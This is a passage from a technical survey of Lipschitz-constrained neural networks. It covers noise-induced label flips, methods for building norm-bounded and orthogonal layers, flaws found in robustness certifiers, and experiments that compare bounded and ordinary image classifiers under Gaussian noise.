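The half-space and cone functions both have Lipschitz constant 1 and equal r on the clean image, and the nearest boundary point is exactly r away in each case. The label changes when u·η exceeds r for the half-space, and when the length of the noise vector η exceeds r for the cone. The table gives the share of noise draws that change the label for r = 36/255 and σ = 0.1.

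| Dimensions | Half-space | Cone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 16% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 37% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 99.6% |
| 3,072 | 7.9% | almost 100% |

Goujon's theorem shows that deep enough ReLU networks can approximate the cone as closely as desired on a bounded region, even when all their weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1. No such network can compute the cone exactly. The Lipschitz constant and the clean margin therefore do not determine the noise error, even when the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary.

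A very steep function can also have almost no noise error. For example, the margin could be 1 everywhere except in a slab 0.001 thick that begins 0.141 from the image. Inside the slab, the margin falls linearly to −1 at the middle and rises back to 1, so its slope has magnitude 2/0.0005 = 4,000. The margin is negative in the middle half of the slab, where noise at σ = 0.1 lands in about 0.07% of draws. This margin is 4,000 times as steep as the half-space's, but noise flips its sign about a hundredth as often. An adversary who can move the image by up to 0.142 can still cause an error. A thinner slab would make the function steeper and the noise error smaller, without moving the errors farther from the image.

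### Fluctuation around the mean noisy margin

Two standard results give the Lipschitz constant a more definite role. Let h(η) be the margin of the clean label after noise η, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of h, which is at most √2 · L. The *Gaussian Poincaré inequality* limits the variance of h:

Var[h(η)] ≤ σ² · E‖∇h(η)‖² ≤ σ²K²,

where E denotes the average over the noise and ∇h is the gradient of h. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, give it in this form. *Gaussian concentration* limits the probability of large deviations. In *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) it appears for noise of level 1. For level σ, and for deviations below the mean h̄ = E[h(η)], it becomes

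P(h(η) ≤ h̄ − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2σ²K²)).

Neither bound depends on the number of dimensions. If K = 1 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the margin is at most 0.1, even though the noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length about 5.54. The label can flip only if the margin falls from its mean h̄ to zero or below, so setting t = h̄ bounds the flip probability by exp(−h̄²/(2σ²K²)) when h̄ is positive.

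The mean in these formulas is the average margin of the noisy copies. Under a Lipschitz constant K, that average can differ from the clean margin by as much as Kσ√d, which again depends on the dimension. The half-space's mean noisy margin is r, the same as its clean margin. The bound on its flip probability is then 37%, well above the true 7.9%. The cone's mean noisy margin is 0.14 − 5.54 = −5.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Its margin stays close to that mean, as the inequalities require, but the label has changed because the margin is negative.

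A small Lipschitz constant keeps the noisy margin from varying much between noise draws. The average margin under noise must also be positive, and one cannot check this from the clean image alone. One could estimate the average by sampling noisy copies of the image, but one could also use those samples to count directly how often the prediction changes.

Delattre and colleagues use the Poincaré inequality for a different purpose, to reduce the number of samples needed when a classifier averages its output over noise. They caution that a bound based on the Lipschitz constant can overstate the variance. In the slab example, the bound σ²K² is 160,000, while the actual variance is about 0.002.

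### Estimating flips from the local slope

The half-space formula also gives an estimate for an ordinary network. Let M be the margin at the clean input and g its gradient there. If the margin changes at a nearly constant rate as far as the noise reaches, then h(η) ≈ M + g·η. The term g·η is normal with standard deviation σ‖g‖, so

P(label flip) ≈ Φ(−M/(σ‖g‖)).

The ratio M/‖g‖ replaces r and is the distance at which the linear approximation reaches zero. This estimate uses the slope, at this one input, of the combination of scores that determines the label. Dividing all the scores by a constant divides both M and ‖g‖ by that constant, so the ratio does not change.

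*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends the formula for the probability that noise changes a prediction from two classes to many. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image can cross the boundary with any of nine other classes, and adding the nine probabilities would count some noise vectors more than once. The extended formula avoids this by using the angles between the nine gradients, and it is exact for linear classifiers. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, the same formula holds in high dimensions for non-Gaussian noise with independent coordinates, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to normal.

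One test compared the estimates for a CIFAR-10 network with the share of 10,000 noisy copies of each image that kept their label. The estimates were accurate at low noise levels and worsened as σ increased, because the linear approximation is less accurate further from the image. In networks trained to have small slopes, they stayed accurate up to higher noise levels. A variant that averages the margin and its gradient over a few noisy copies did slightly better, probably because the mean noisy margin can differ from the clean one. For 50 images on a graphics processor, counting label changes took 20 minutes, the local formula 2 seconds and the averaged variant 6 seconds. The softmax probability of the predicted class was a poor substitute because it doesn't depend on the noise level.

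The Jacobian gives a similar estimate for the movement of all the scores. Near the input, score i moves by Σⱼ Jᵢⱼηⱼ. The coordinates of the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², so the cross terms average to zero and the mean square of this movement is σ² Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ². Adding over the scores gives

E‖Jη‖² = σ² · ‖J‖²_F,

where ‖J‖_F, the *Frobenius norm*, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive the formula for class probabilities instead of scores. In thousands of fully connected networks, they found that a smaller norm tended to go with better accuracy on new images. The same quantity is still in use. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies it to networks that predict the consequences of actions, and reports a lower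 value after training on noisy inputs in every task.

The squared Frobenius norm of J is the sum of its squared singular values, and the spectral norm, which is the local slope, is the largest singular value. For a network with ten scores, J has at most ten nonzero singular values, so ‖J‖_F is at most √10 times the local slope. If that slope is 1 and the linear approximation holds, noise at σ = 0.1 moves the ten scores by at most about 0.32 in root mean square, while a perturbation of the same length, 5.54, in the steepest direction would move them by 5.54.

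### The two-layer network under noise

The two-layer network from the earlier sections has only two inputs, so we can make an exact comparison. At the input (0.65, 0.6), its margin is 0.4, its certified radius is 0.1 and the true boundary is 0.4 away. In two dimensions, the probability that the noise is longer than r is exp(−r²/(2σ²)). The table gives the results for σ = 0.2.

| Basis of the calculation | Share of draws that change the label |
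|---|---|
| Certified radius, 0.1 | at most 88% |
| True distance to the boundary, 0.4 | at most 13.5% |
| Margin of 0.4 and gradient of length 1 | about 2.3% |
| **Exact rate** | **2.3%** |

The certificate rules out flips only for noise shorter than 0.1, and 88% of draws are longer than that, so it guarantees only that the flip probability is at most 88%. Replacing the certified radius with the true distance to the boundary, 0.4, lowers this limit to 13.5%. The actual probability is 2.3%, or Φ(−2), because the direction of the noise also matters. Noise causes a flip only if it lowers the second input by more than 0.4, which is two standard deviations. The local estimate is exact here because the margin is linear between the input and the boundary.

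The movement of the scores is a misleading guide to whether the label changes. The Jacobian at this input has rows (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), so its squared Frobenius norm is 8.5. The root-mean-square movement of the scores is about √(0.04 × 8.5) ≈ 0.58, which is more than the margin. Most of this movement comes from the first input coordinate, which does not affect the label.

### From noise error to the nearest error

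Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the half-space formula in the opposite direction. If noise of level σ causes errors around a correctly labelled image with probability μ, and the errors fill a half-space, then the nearest error is at distance

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image the noise has length 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. A network can thus be right on 99% of noisy copies and still have an adversarial perturbation that is hard to see, without any strange folds in its boundary.

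An experiment tested how well the half-space formula fits real networks. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. The networks included ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, and ordinary and noise-trained networks for ImageNet. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

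For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula roughly predicts the distance to one specific error, but not to the closest error of any kind. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle".

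Ford and colleagues also use the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem from the 1970s, to derive a result that requires no assumption about the boundary's shape. Among all error regions that noise hits with the same probability, a half-space gives the noisy copies of an image the largest median distance to an error. So if the noise error μ around an image is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a noise error of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network. To increase that distance to 0.5, the noise error would have to fall below about 3 in 10 million.

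This theorem applies only to the noisy copies, not to the clean image. If a network misclassified every point more than 5.71 from the clean image and no others, noise at σ = 0.1 would cause an error in about 1% of draws, but the nearest error to the clean image would be 5.71 away. The link between noise error and adversarial perturbations of clean images is therefore an observation about trained networks, well supported for the networks that Ford and colleagues measured.

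The isoperimetric inequality also improves on the concentration bound. Let m be the median of the noisy margin, assumed positive. At least half of the noisy copies have a margin of at least m, and every point less than m/K from one of them still has a positive margin. By the inequality, a noisy copy lands in this larger region with probability at least Φ(m/(σK)), so the flip probability is at most Φ(−m/(σK)). For the half-space, this bound equals the true flip probability. The clean margin doesn't determine m, just as it doesn't determine the mean.

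If a network's boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the noise, moving it away from the images should sharply reduce flips. At σ = 0.1, doubling the distance from 0.141 to 0.282 would cut them from 7.9% to 0.24%. Adversarial training aims to move the boundary this way, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified. It also raised accuracy from 59% to 83% under shot noise, the graininess that comes from counting small numbers of photons. But on images with severely reduced contrast, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 55%.

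Image compression also affects the error measured under noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet benchmark comes as compressed JPEG files. A network trained with noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the released files. Errors on those files, including the ones in the comparison of AlexNet and ResNet-50, therefore reflect compression as well as noise.

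MNIST provided a clear exception to the link between the two kinds of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained to resist small changes in every pixel. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. On clean digits, their accuracies were 98.4% and 99.2%. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap under noise to a shortcut: the network compares each pixel with a threshold, so small changes have no effect. Gaussian noise can defeat this defence because it changes some pixels by a large amount. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, noise at σ = 0.3 would turn about 5% of black pixels white, or about 37 pixels if all 784 were black.

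## How Lipschitz bounds are imposed in training, and what they cost

A training method can encourage a small Lipschitz constant by penalizing large weights, or guarantee one by allowing only weights within a limit. The guarantee is essential for certificates, because a certified radius is the margin divided by an upper bound on the constant, and that bound must be proven. It matters less for noise error, which depends on the function the network has learned and not on whether a bound on it can be proven.

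### Penalties

Yoshida and Miyato (2017) add the squared spectral norm of every weight matrix to the training loss:

loss + (λ/2) · Σ ‖Wᵢ‖².

The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes a large norm. The penalty acts only on the direction that a matrix stretches most. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, its gradient is 2λ for the first entry and 0 for the second, whereas ordinary weight decay would shrink both. Training settles where reducing the norm further would raise the classification loss by more than it would lower the penalty, and nobody knows in advance what the norm will be at that point.

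Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, aim at a definite value. Their penalty for each matrix is

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F,

which is zero only when every singular value of W is 1. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is the same as one step of a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. It replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which turns each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. During training, however, only a few such steps are affordable after each weight update, and the next update moves the weights away again. The norms end up near 1 rather than at 1, and a norm of 1.02 in each of 50 layers multiplies to 2.7.

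In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) trained an MNIST network with 500 hidden units and penalised the product of its two matrix norms. The penalty enlarged the radii they could certify, but strengthening it further reduced accuracy on clean digits and eventually no longer enlarged the radii. The same happened on the training digits, so the network was underfitting. Penalising the product constrains the layers jointly, which Couellan has since argued is better than capping each one separately. Pauli and colleagues train under a semidefinite bound on the whole network.

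### Projection and normalisation

Gouk and colleagues let the optimiser take an ordinary step and then correct the result:

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

Here λ is the largest norm allowed. A matrix whose norm is at most λ stays unchanged, and a larger one is scaled down until its norm equals λ. The scaling shrinks every entry by the same factor, so with λ = 1, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5 ends up with 1 and 0.25, although reducing the 2 to 1 would have been enough.

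Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues published in 2018, performs a similar division inside the network. The layer applies W/‖W‖, and the gradients account for the division. This makes the norm 1 even when the norm of W was already below 1. Both methods would guarantee their limit if ‖W‖ were exact, but in practice power iteration only approximates it.

### An orthogonal matrix from free parameters

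Exact constructions need no correction. The optimiser changes a matrix θ freely, and a fixed formula turns θ into the matrix that the layer applies. The Cayley map, which Trockman and Kolter brought to convolutional networks in 2021, has two steps:

A = θ − θᵀ,

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The matrix A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so Az is perpendicular to z for every vector z. By Pythagoras, z + Az and z − Az both have squared length ‖z‖² + ‖Az‖². I + A therefore sends no nonzero vector to zero, so for every input y there is exactly one z with z + Az = y. The output, Qy = z − Az, has the same length as y whatever θ is, and since Q is linear it also preserves distances.

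Suppose θ has the rows (3, 0.2) and (0.7, −1). Then A has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), and Q has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. If a training step raises the 0.7 to 1.2, Q becomes a 90-degree rotation, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Q remains orthogonal after any training step.

A Fourier transform splits a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley map can make each matrix orthogonal. This requires a matrix inversion for every frequency, so the computation grows with the number of pixels and with the cube of the number of channels (the separate feature maps that a layer handles).

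The exponential exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses this exponential, but a computer can sum only finitely many terms. For the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of √1.25 ≈ 1.12. SOC keeps five terms in training and twelve afterwards, which makes the error far smaller, but *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* notes that truncating the series can still leave a layer that is not quite 1-Lipschitz.

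### From AOL to LipNeXt

Later constructions mostly try to avoid inverting large matrices. AOL, for "almost orthogonal Lipschitz", multiplies each column i of a free matrix P by

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The rescaled matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. If the columns of P are perpendicular, the rescaling only changes their lengths to 1. Otherwise, the rescaled matrix shrinks inputs in some directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has singular values 1.62 and 0.62 before rescaling, and 1 and 0.41 after.

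SLL applies the same idea to CPL, the 1-Lipschitz residual block x − (2/‖W‖²)WᵀReLU(Wx + b). It replaces the single factor 2/‖W‖² with a separate factor for each hidden unit, which it calculates from the weights without power iteration. The Sandwich layer puts the activation between two weight matrices built from one Cayley map so that the layer automatically meets LipSDP's condition.

BRO, the block reflector layer of *Enhancing Certified Robustness*, applies

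W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a tall, narrow free matrix. This is a reflection: it reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors alone. With V = (1, 1), for example, the vector (1, 1) becomes (−1, −1) and (1, −1) stays put. The inversion involves only as many rows as V has columns. The drawback is that a reflection is always symmetric, so a single BRO layer cannot produce the rotation in the Cayley example.

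*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes the formula from the network. The weight matrix X starts orthogonal, and each training step multiplies it by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix calculated from the gradient. This is called manifold optimisation, because the weights move along the surface of orthogonal matrices instead of leaving it and returning. Since the steps are small, the first few terms of the series for exp(Δ) are accurate enough. When Δ has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, LipNeXt stops at the Δ²/2 term, and multiplying by the shortened series stretches vectors by at most two parts in ten million. Once per epoch, LipNeXt resets every singular value of X to 1.

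The method works on square matrices but not on convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image. They therefore shift some channels by one pixel in each direction and use the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

| Layer | What it guarantees | Main cost |
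|---|---|---|
| AOL | Norm at most 1; some directions may shrink | A rescaling in training, nothing extra afterwards |
| SLL | Whole residual block is 1-Lipschitz; some directions may shrink | Two convolutions per layer, in training and in use |
| Sandwich | Layer and activation together are 1-Lipschitz | A matrix inversion at every frequency |
| BRO | Orthogonal, apart from rounding | Smaller inversions, plus Fourier transforms in training and in use |
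| LipNeXt | Orthogonal after each reset, very nearly so in between | Up to five matrix multiplications per update; no learned convolutions |

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven earlier constructions with the same network design, loss and training time. After 24 hours on one graphics processor, SOC had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 66.3% at radius 36/255, and Cayley had the lowest, 61.1%, each at its best network size. An epoch with SOC took about three times as long as one with ordinary convolutions. The largest network built with LOT, which computes an inverse square root by iteration, did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. Larger networks often did worse than medium ones because they completed fewer epochs. Weighing accuracy against time and memory, Prach and colleagues favoured CPL, which reached 65.2%.

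The choice of layer now seems to matter less than it did. *Enhancing Certified Robustness* tested seven types of convolutional layer in one newer network design, using millions of generated training images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. BRO scored highest, but ordinary convolutions with a Lipschitz penalty reached 78.1%. Some of the networks had fewer layers to save memory, so even this small spread isn't purely an effect of the layer type. An exact construction gives a bound that is known in advance, but in this test it added almost no accuracy.

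### Understated norms and false certificates

A penalised network can have a valid certificate if someone computes true upper bounds on its layers' norms after training. Power iteration does not give upper bounds, because each estimate is the stretch of a particular vector and so cannot exceed the norm. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose norm is 2, starting from (0.1, 1) gives the estimates 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. Starting from (0, 1) gives 1 at every step, though a random start will almost never cause this. If each of ten layers has its norm underestimated by 1%, the product is about 10% too small and every certified radius is about 11% too large.

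Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, using the fact that a matrix's Frobenius norm is never less than its spectral norm. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the singular values and makes the largest one dominate the others more. Taking the matching root of the Frobenius norm (a square root after one step, a fourth root after two) then gives a closer bound each time. For the same matrix, the bounds after zero, one and two steps are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

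Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, use Gram iteration in a certifier whose code they proved correct by computer. They also found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues had released with their 2021 training method:

- A mistake in the power iteration code made the computed constants far too small when a layer had small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the function the same. The program then gave the altered network the 98.42% at radius 1.58 mentioned earlier. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test digits, fewer than Brau and colleagues suggest.
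- The program certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives only zeros.
- Rounding produced a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very tiny weights.

These flaws let a dishonest supplier of a network or an input obtain false certificates, but they are only weak evidence that published accuracies are wrong. When Tobler and colleagues trained MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the normal way, their proven certifier gave certified accuracies within 0.22 percentage points of the flawed program's. The proven certifier needed more computing time, taking hours to bound the CIFAR-10 network.

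A certifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds its sums. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found such certificates from the proven certifier. For normally trained networks they appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search of the test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then added a bias of a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. The Lipschitz bound did not change, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. The search then found counterexamples to 24 of 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3, and to 7.9% of those for a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network at 0.141. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and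 rejects every certificate that the search refuted.

### What bounded ReLU networks can represent

The remaining objection is that a layer-wise bound excludes useful functions that the Lipschitz constant itself would permit. Huster and colleagues prove this for distance measured by the largest coordinate difference. Along a straight line through the input space, each output has a total, defined as the sum of every rise and fall in its slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends. For |x|, the slope rises from −1 to 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Each input coordinate has a constant slope between −1 and 1, so its total is at most 2. A linear layer multiplies the largest total by no more than its norm, and ReLU never raises it. A network with layer-wise bound k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so |x| requires a bound of at least 2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. A sine wave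 over the whole line would require an infinite bound.

The paper extends the limit to Euclidean distance by stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. This is false, because the column (1, 1) has row sums of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Goujon's ReLU approximations of |x|, which have a layer-wise bound of 1, are a counterexample to the extension.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse explain in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* why ReLU networks lose slope when their Lipschitz constant is bounded in Euclidean distance. If no weight matrix has a norm above 1, the network's slope can reach 1 at an input only if no layer shortens the gradient there. A ReLU unit that is off removes its share of the gradient, so every unit that carries part of the gradient must be on. If this holds at almost every input, the network is linear. The function |x| has a slope of magnitude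 1 on both sides of zero but isn't linear, so such a network can only approximate it. If each of ten layers in an ordinary stack removes half of the squared gradient norm, 1/32 of the slope remains, and margins and certified radii shrink with it.

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed as a replacement for ReLU, sorts the numbers in each small group instead of setting negative ones to zero. With groups of two, also called MaxMin, it turns (a, b) into the larger number followed by the smaller. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so none of the gradient is lost. A GroupSort network can then compute |x| with two weight matrices of norm 1. The first maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second takes the difference and divides by √2. Anil and colleagues prove that norm-bounded GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and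 colleagues caution that the proof defines distance as the largest coordinate difference and does not carry over directly to Euclidean distance.

ReLU can also compute MaxMin when it is placed in a residual block. The block x − 2WᵀReLU(Wx) with W = (−1, 1)/√2 is 1-Lipschitz and puts the larger of two inputs first. For the input (1, 3), Wx is √2, so the block adds 2 to the first number and subtracts 2 from the second, giving (3, 1). For (3, 1), Wx is negative, so nothing changes. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, build on this to prove that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

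Their first theorem leaves a practical gap because it covers only networks that are 1-Lipschitz overall but doesn't limit the norm of the linear map at the input, which existing networks of this kind limit to 1. The second theorem uses explicit limits throughout and needs only three more units per layer than there are inputs, but it applies to a new design with extra linear maps between the blocks. In their extension to several outputs, as in a classifier with many classes, the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. The objection therefore holds against plain, fairly shallow ReLU networks, but not against bounded networks in general.

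The limit on the Lipschitz constant also does not by itself prevent large radii on the training data. Huster and colleagues show that if images of different classes are more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c labels them all correctly with a radius of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away, which would allow a radius of 2.29, or 16 times 36/255. Huster and colleagues add that the function in their proof would probably do badly on new images, so the hard part is finding a function that also generalises.

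### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

BRONet, a network made of BRO layers, and LipNeXt have the best recent results. All the certified figures below are for worst-case perturbations, not random noise.

| Network | Data set | Generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 36/255 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 36/255 |
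| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 36/255 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 36/255 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 36/255 |
| BRONet | ImageNet | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 36/255 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
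| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | no | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

The last two rows are separate networks, each trained for its own radius, and training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Even the better of the two is far less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, which labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. A bounded network is more accurate under noise only if the noise lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy more than the bounded network's, and by more than this gap.

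The ranking of the networks also depends on the radius. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, trained without generated images, certifies 43.3% of CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255. An AOL network from 2022 certifies 49.0%, although its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

Large Lipschitz-constrained networks have become more practical to train. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on eight processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million parameters. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

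On CIFAR-10, larger networks need more training data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without adding data, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell, a form of overfitting. Adding images generated by a diffusion model solved this, raising certified accuracy by 6.0 points for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Such images also raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on ImageNet.

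According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5 points of certified accuracy for each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set. BRONet's four million generated images enlarged a set of 50,000 about 80-fold. That is more than six doublings, which at that rate would have added around 30 points. Either generated images help much less than new photographs, or the rate does not hold for sets this large.

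## Experiments on bounded networks under random noise

Typical Gaussian noise has a much larger norm than the radii that bounded networks certify, so certified accuracy does not measure how many errors these networks make under noise. Few researchers have measured this directly by training bounded and ordinary networks, adding noise to the test inputs and counting the errors. Most of them used small networks and small greyscale images, and they disagree about how much the Lipschitz bound helps.

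### What a fair test needs

A comparison under noise should use bounded and ordinary networks with similar accuracy on clean inputs. If the bounded network is six points less accurate on clean inputs, its error under noise reflects both the accuracy lost to the constraint and any protection the constraint provides. Subtracting the clean error isolates the effect of the noise but hides the lost accuracy.

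Each method also needs several training runs, because networks that start from different random weights end up with different accuracies. In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) trained every network in their comparison five times. The standard deviation of clean accuracy across the five runs was between 0.05 and 0.30 percentage points on two sets of 28 × 28 images, and between 0.61 and 0.76 points on CIFAR-10. A one-point gap between two CIFAR-10 networks, each trained once, could easily be due to chance.

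Testing at a single noise level isn't enough either. In the earlier example with dogs and cats, the large-radius classifier made more errors than the accurate one at σ = 0.4 but fewer at σ = 0.5.

The scale of the pixels and the handling of values that noise pushes out of range also affect the result. *ConwayNet* (2026) describes the procedure for Gaussian noise in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The procedure scales the pixels to lie between 0 and 1, adds the noise, clips values outside that range and rounds down to one of the 256 levels of an 8-bit image. It then standardises the pixels by subtracting the training set's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

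Clipping makes a large difference for digits on a black background. A black pixel can't get darker, so clipping removes the negative half of its noise. On an all-black 28 × 28 image, noise at σ = 0.3 has a typical length of 8.4 before clipping and 5.9 after. The remaining noise brightens each pixel by 0.12 on average, so part of the disturbance is the same in every draw.

The order of adding noise and standardising the pixels also matters. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so noise of level 0.1 added after standardising is equivalent to 0.031 on the original scale. A Lipschitz constant measured on standardised pixels must be multiplied by about 3.2 to apply to the original pixels.

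Finally, experiments need to estimate the Lipschitz constant of every network, including the unconstrained one, with the same method. Without these estimates, readers can't tell whether the constraint lowered the constant, or whether networks with lower constants made fewer errors. It also helps to report margins, because rescaling a network's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not the labels it predicts.

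### A semidefinite penalty on MNIST

Pauli and colleagues made LipSDP part of training. They fixed in advance its weights λᵢ, one per hidden unit, for example from a LipSDP calculation on a trained network. With these weights fixed, the LipSDP condition is linear in L² and in the network's weight matrices, so a solver can adjust the matrices as well as the bound.

Training uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the matrices. Gradient descent adjusts the first copy to lower the classification loss, and the solver adjusts the second to lower L². Both steps penalise the distance between the copies, and a correction term that accumulates the remaining difference pushes them together. In a second version, the user chooses the bound before training and the second copy satisfies it throughout.

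For MNIST, the network first pools each image down to 14 × 14 pixels and then has one hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

| Training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Weight decay | 0.26 | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Lipschitz penalty | 0.20 | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The Lipschitz penalty reduced the bound by a factor of about 11 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or 20 digits in 10,000. Weight decay reached a similar bound but lowered accuracy by six points. On an easy task, then, training can lower a fairly tight bound with almost no loss of clean accuracy, though here it took 45 times as long.

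The noise test is less informative. Pauli and colleagues added Gaussian noise and uniform noise separately to images of digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They report an advantage for the Lipschitz network when the Gaussian noise has a low σ or the uniform noise has a narrow range. They show the accuracies only in a graph and don't mention clipping or repeated training runs.

A nearly flat decision boundary would produce a benefit that fades as the noise grows. Doubling an image's distance to the boundary from σ to 2σ cuts the chance of a label flip from 16% to 2.3%, but with five times as much noise, the same doubling cuts it only from 42% to 34%.

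The elevenfold drop in the bound probably overstates the gain in robustness, because part of the drop may come from smaller scores. The Lipschitz network had more than twice the ordinary network's loss at almost the same accuracy, which suggests smaller margins. As a rough guide, in a two-class problem where every input has the same margin, losses of 0.09 and 0.20 correspond to margins of 2.4 and 1.5. With those margins, the ratio of margin to bound would have risen about sevenfold.

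The weight-decay network is also a poor control for the noise test. It matches the Lipschitz network's bound, but its clean accuracy is six points lower. Testing a network with milder weight decay and a clean accuracy near 96% would have shown whether the semidefinite penalty protects against noise any better than weight decay, which takes much less computation.

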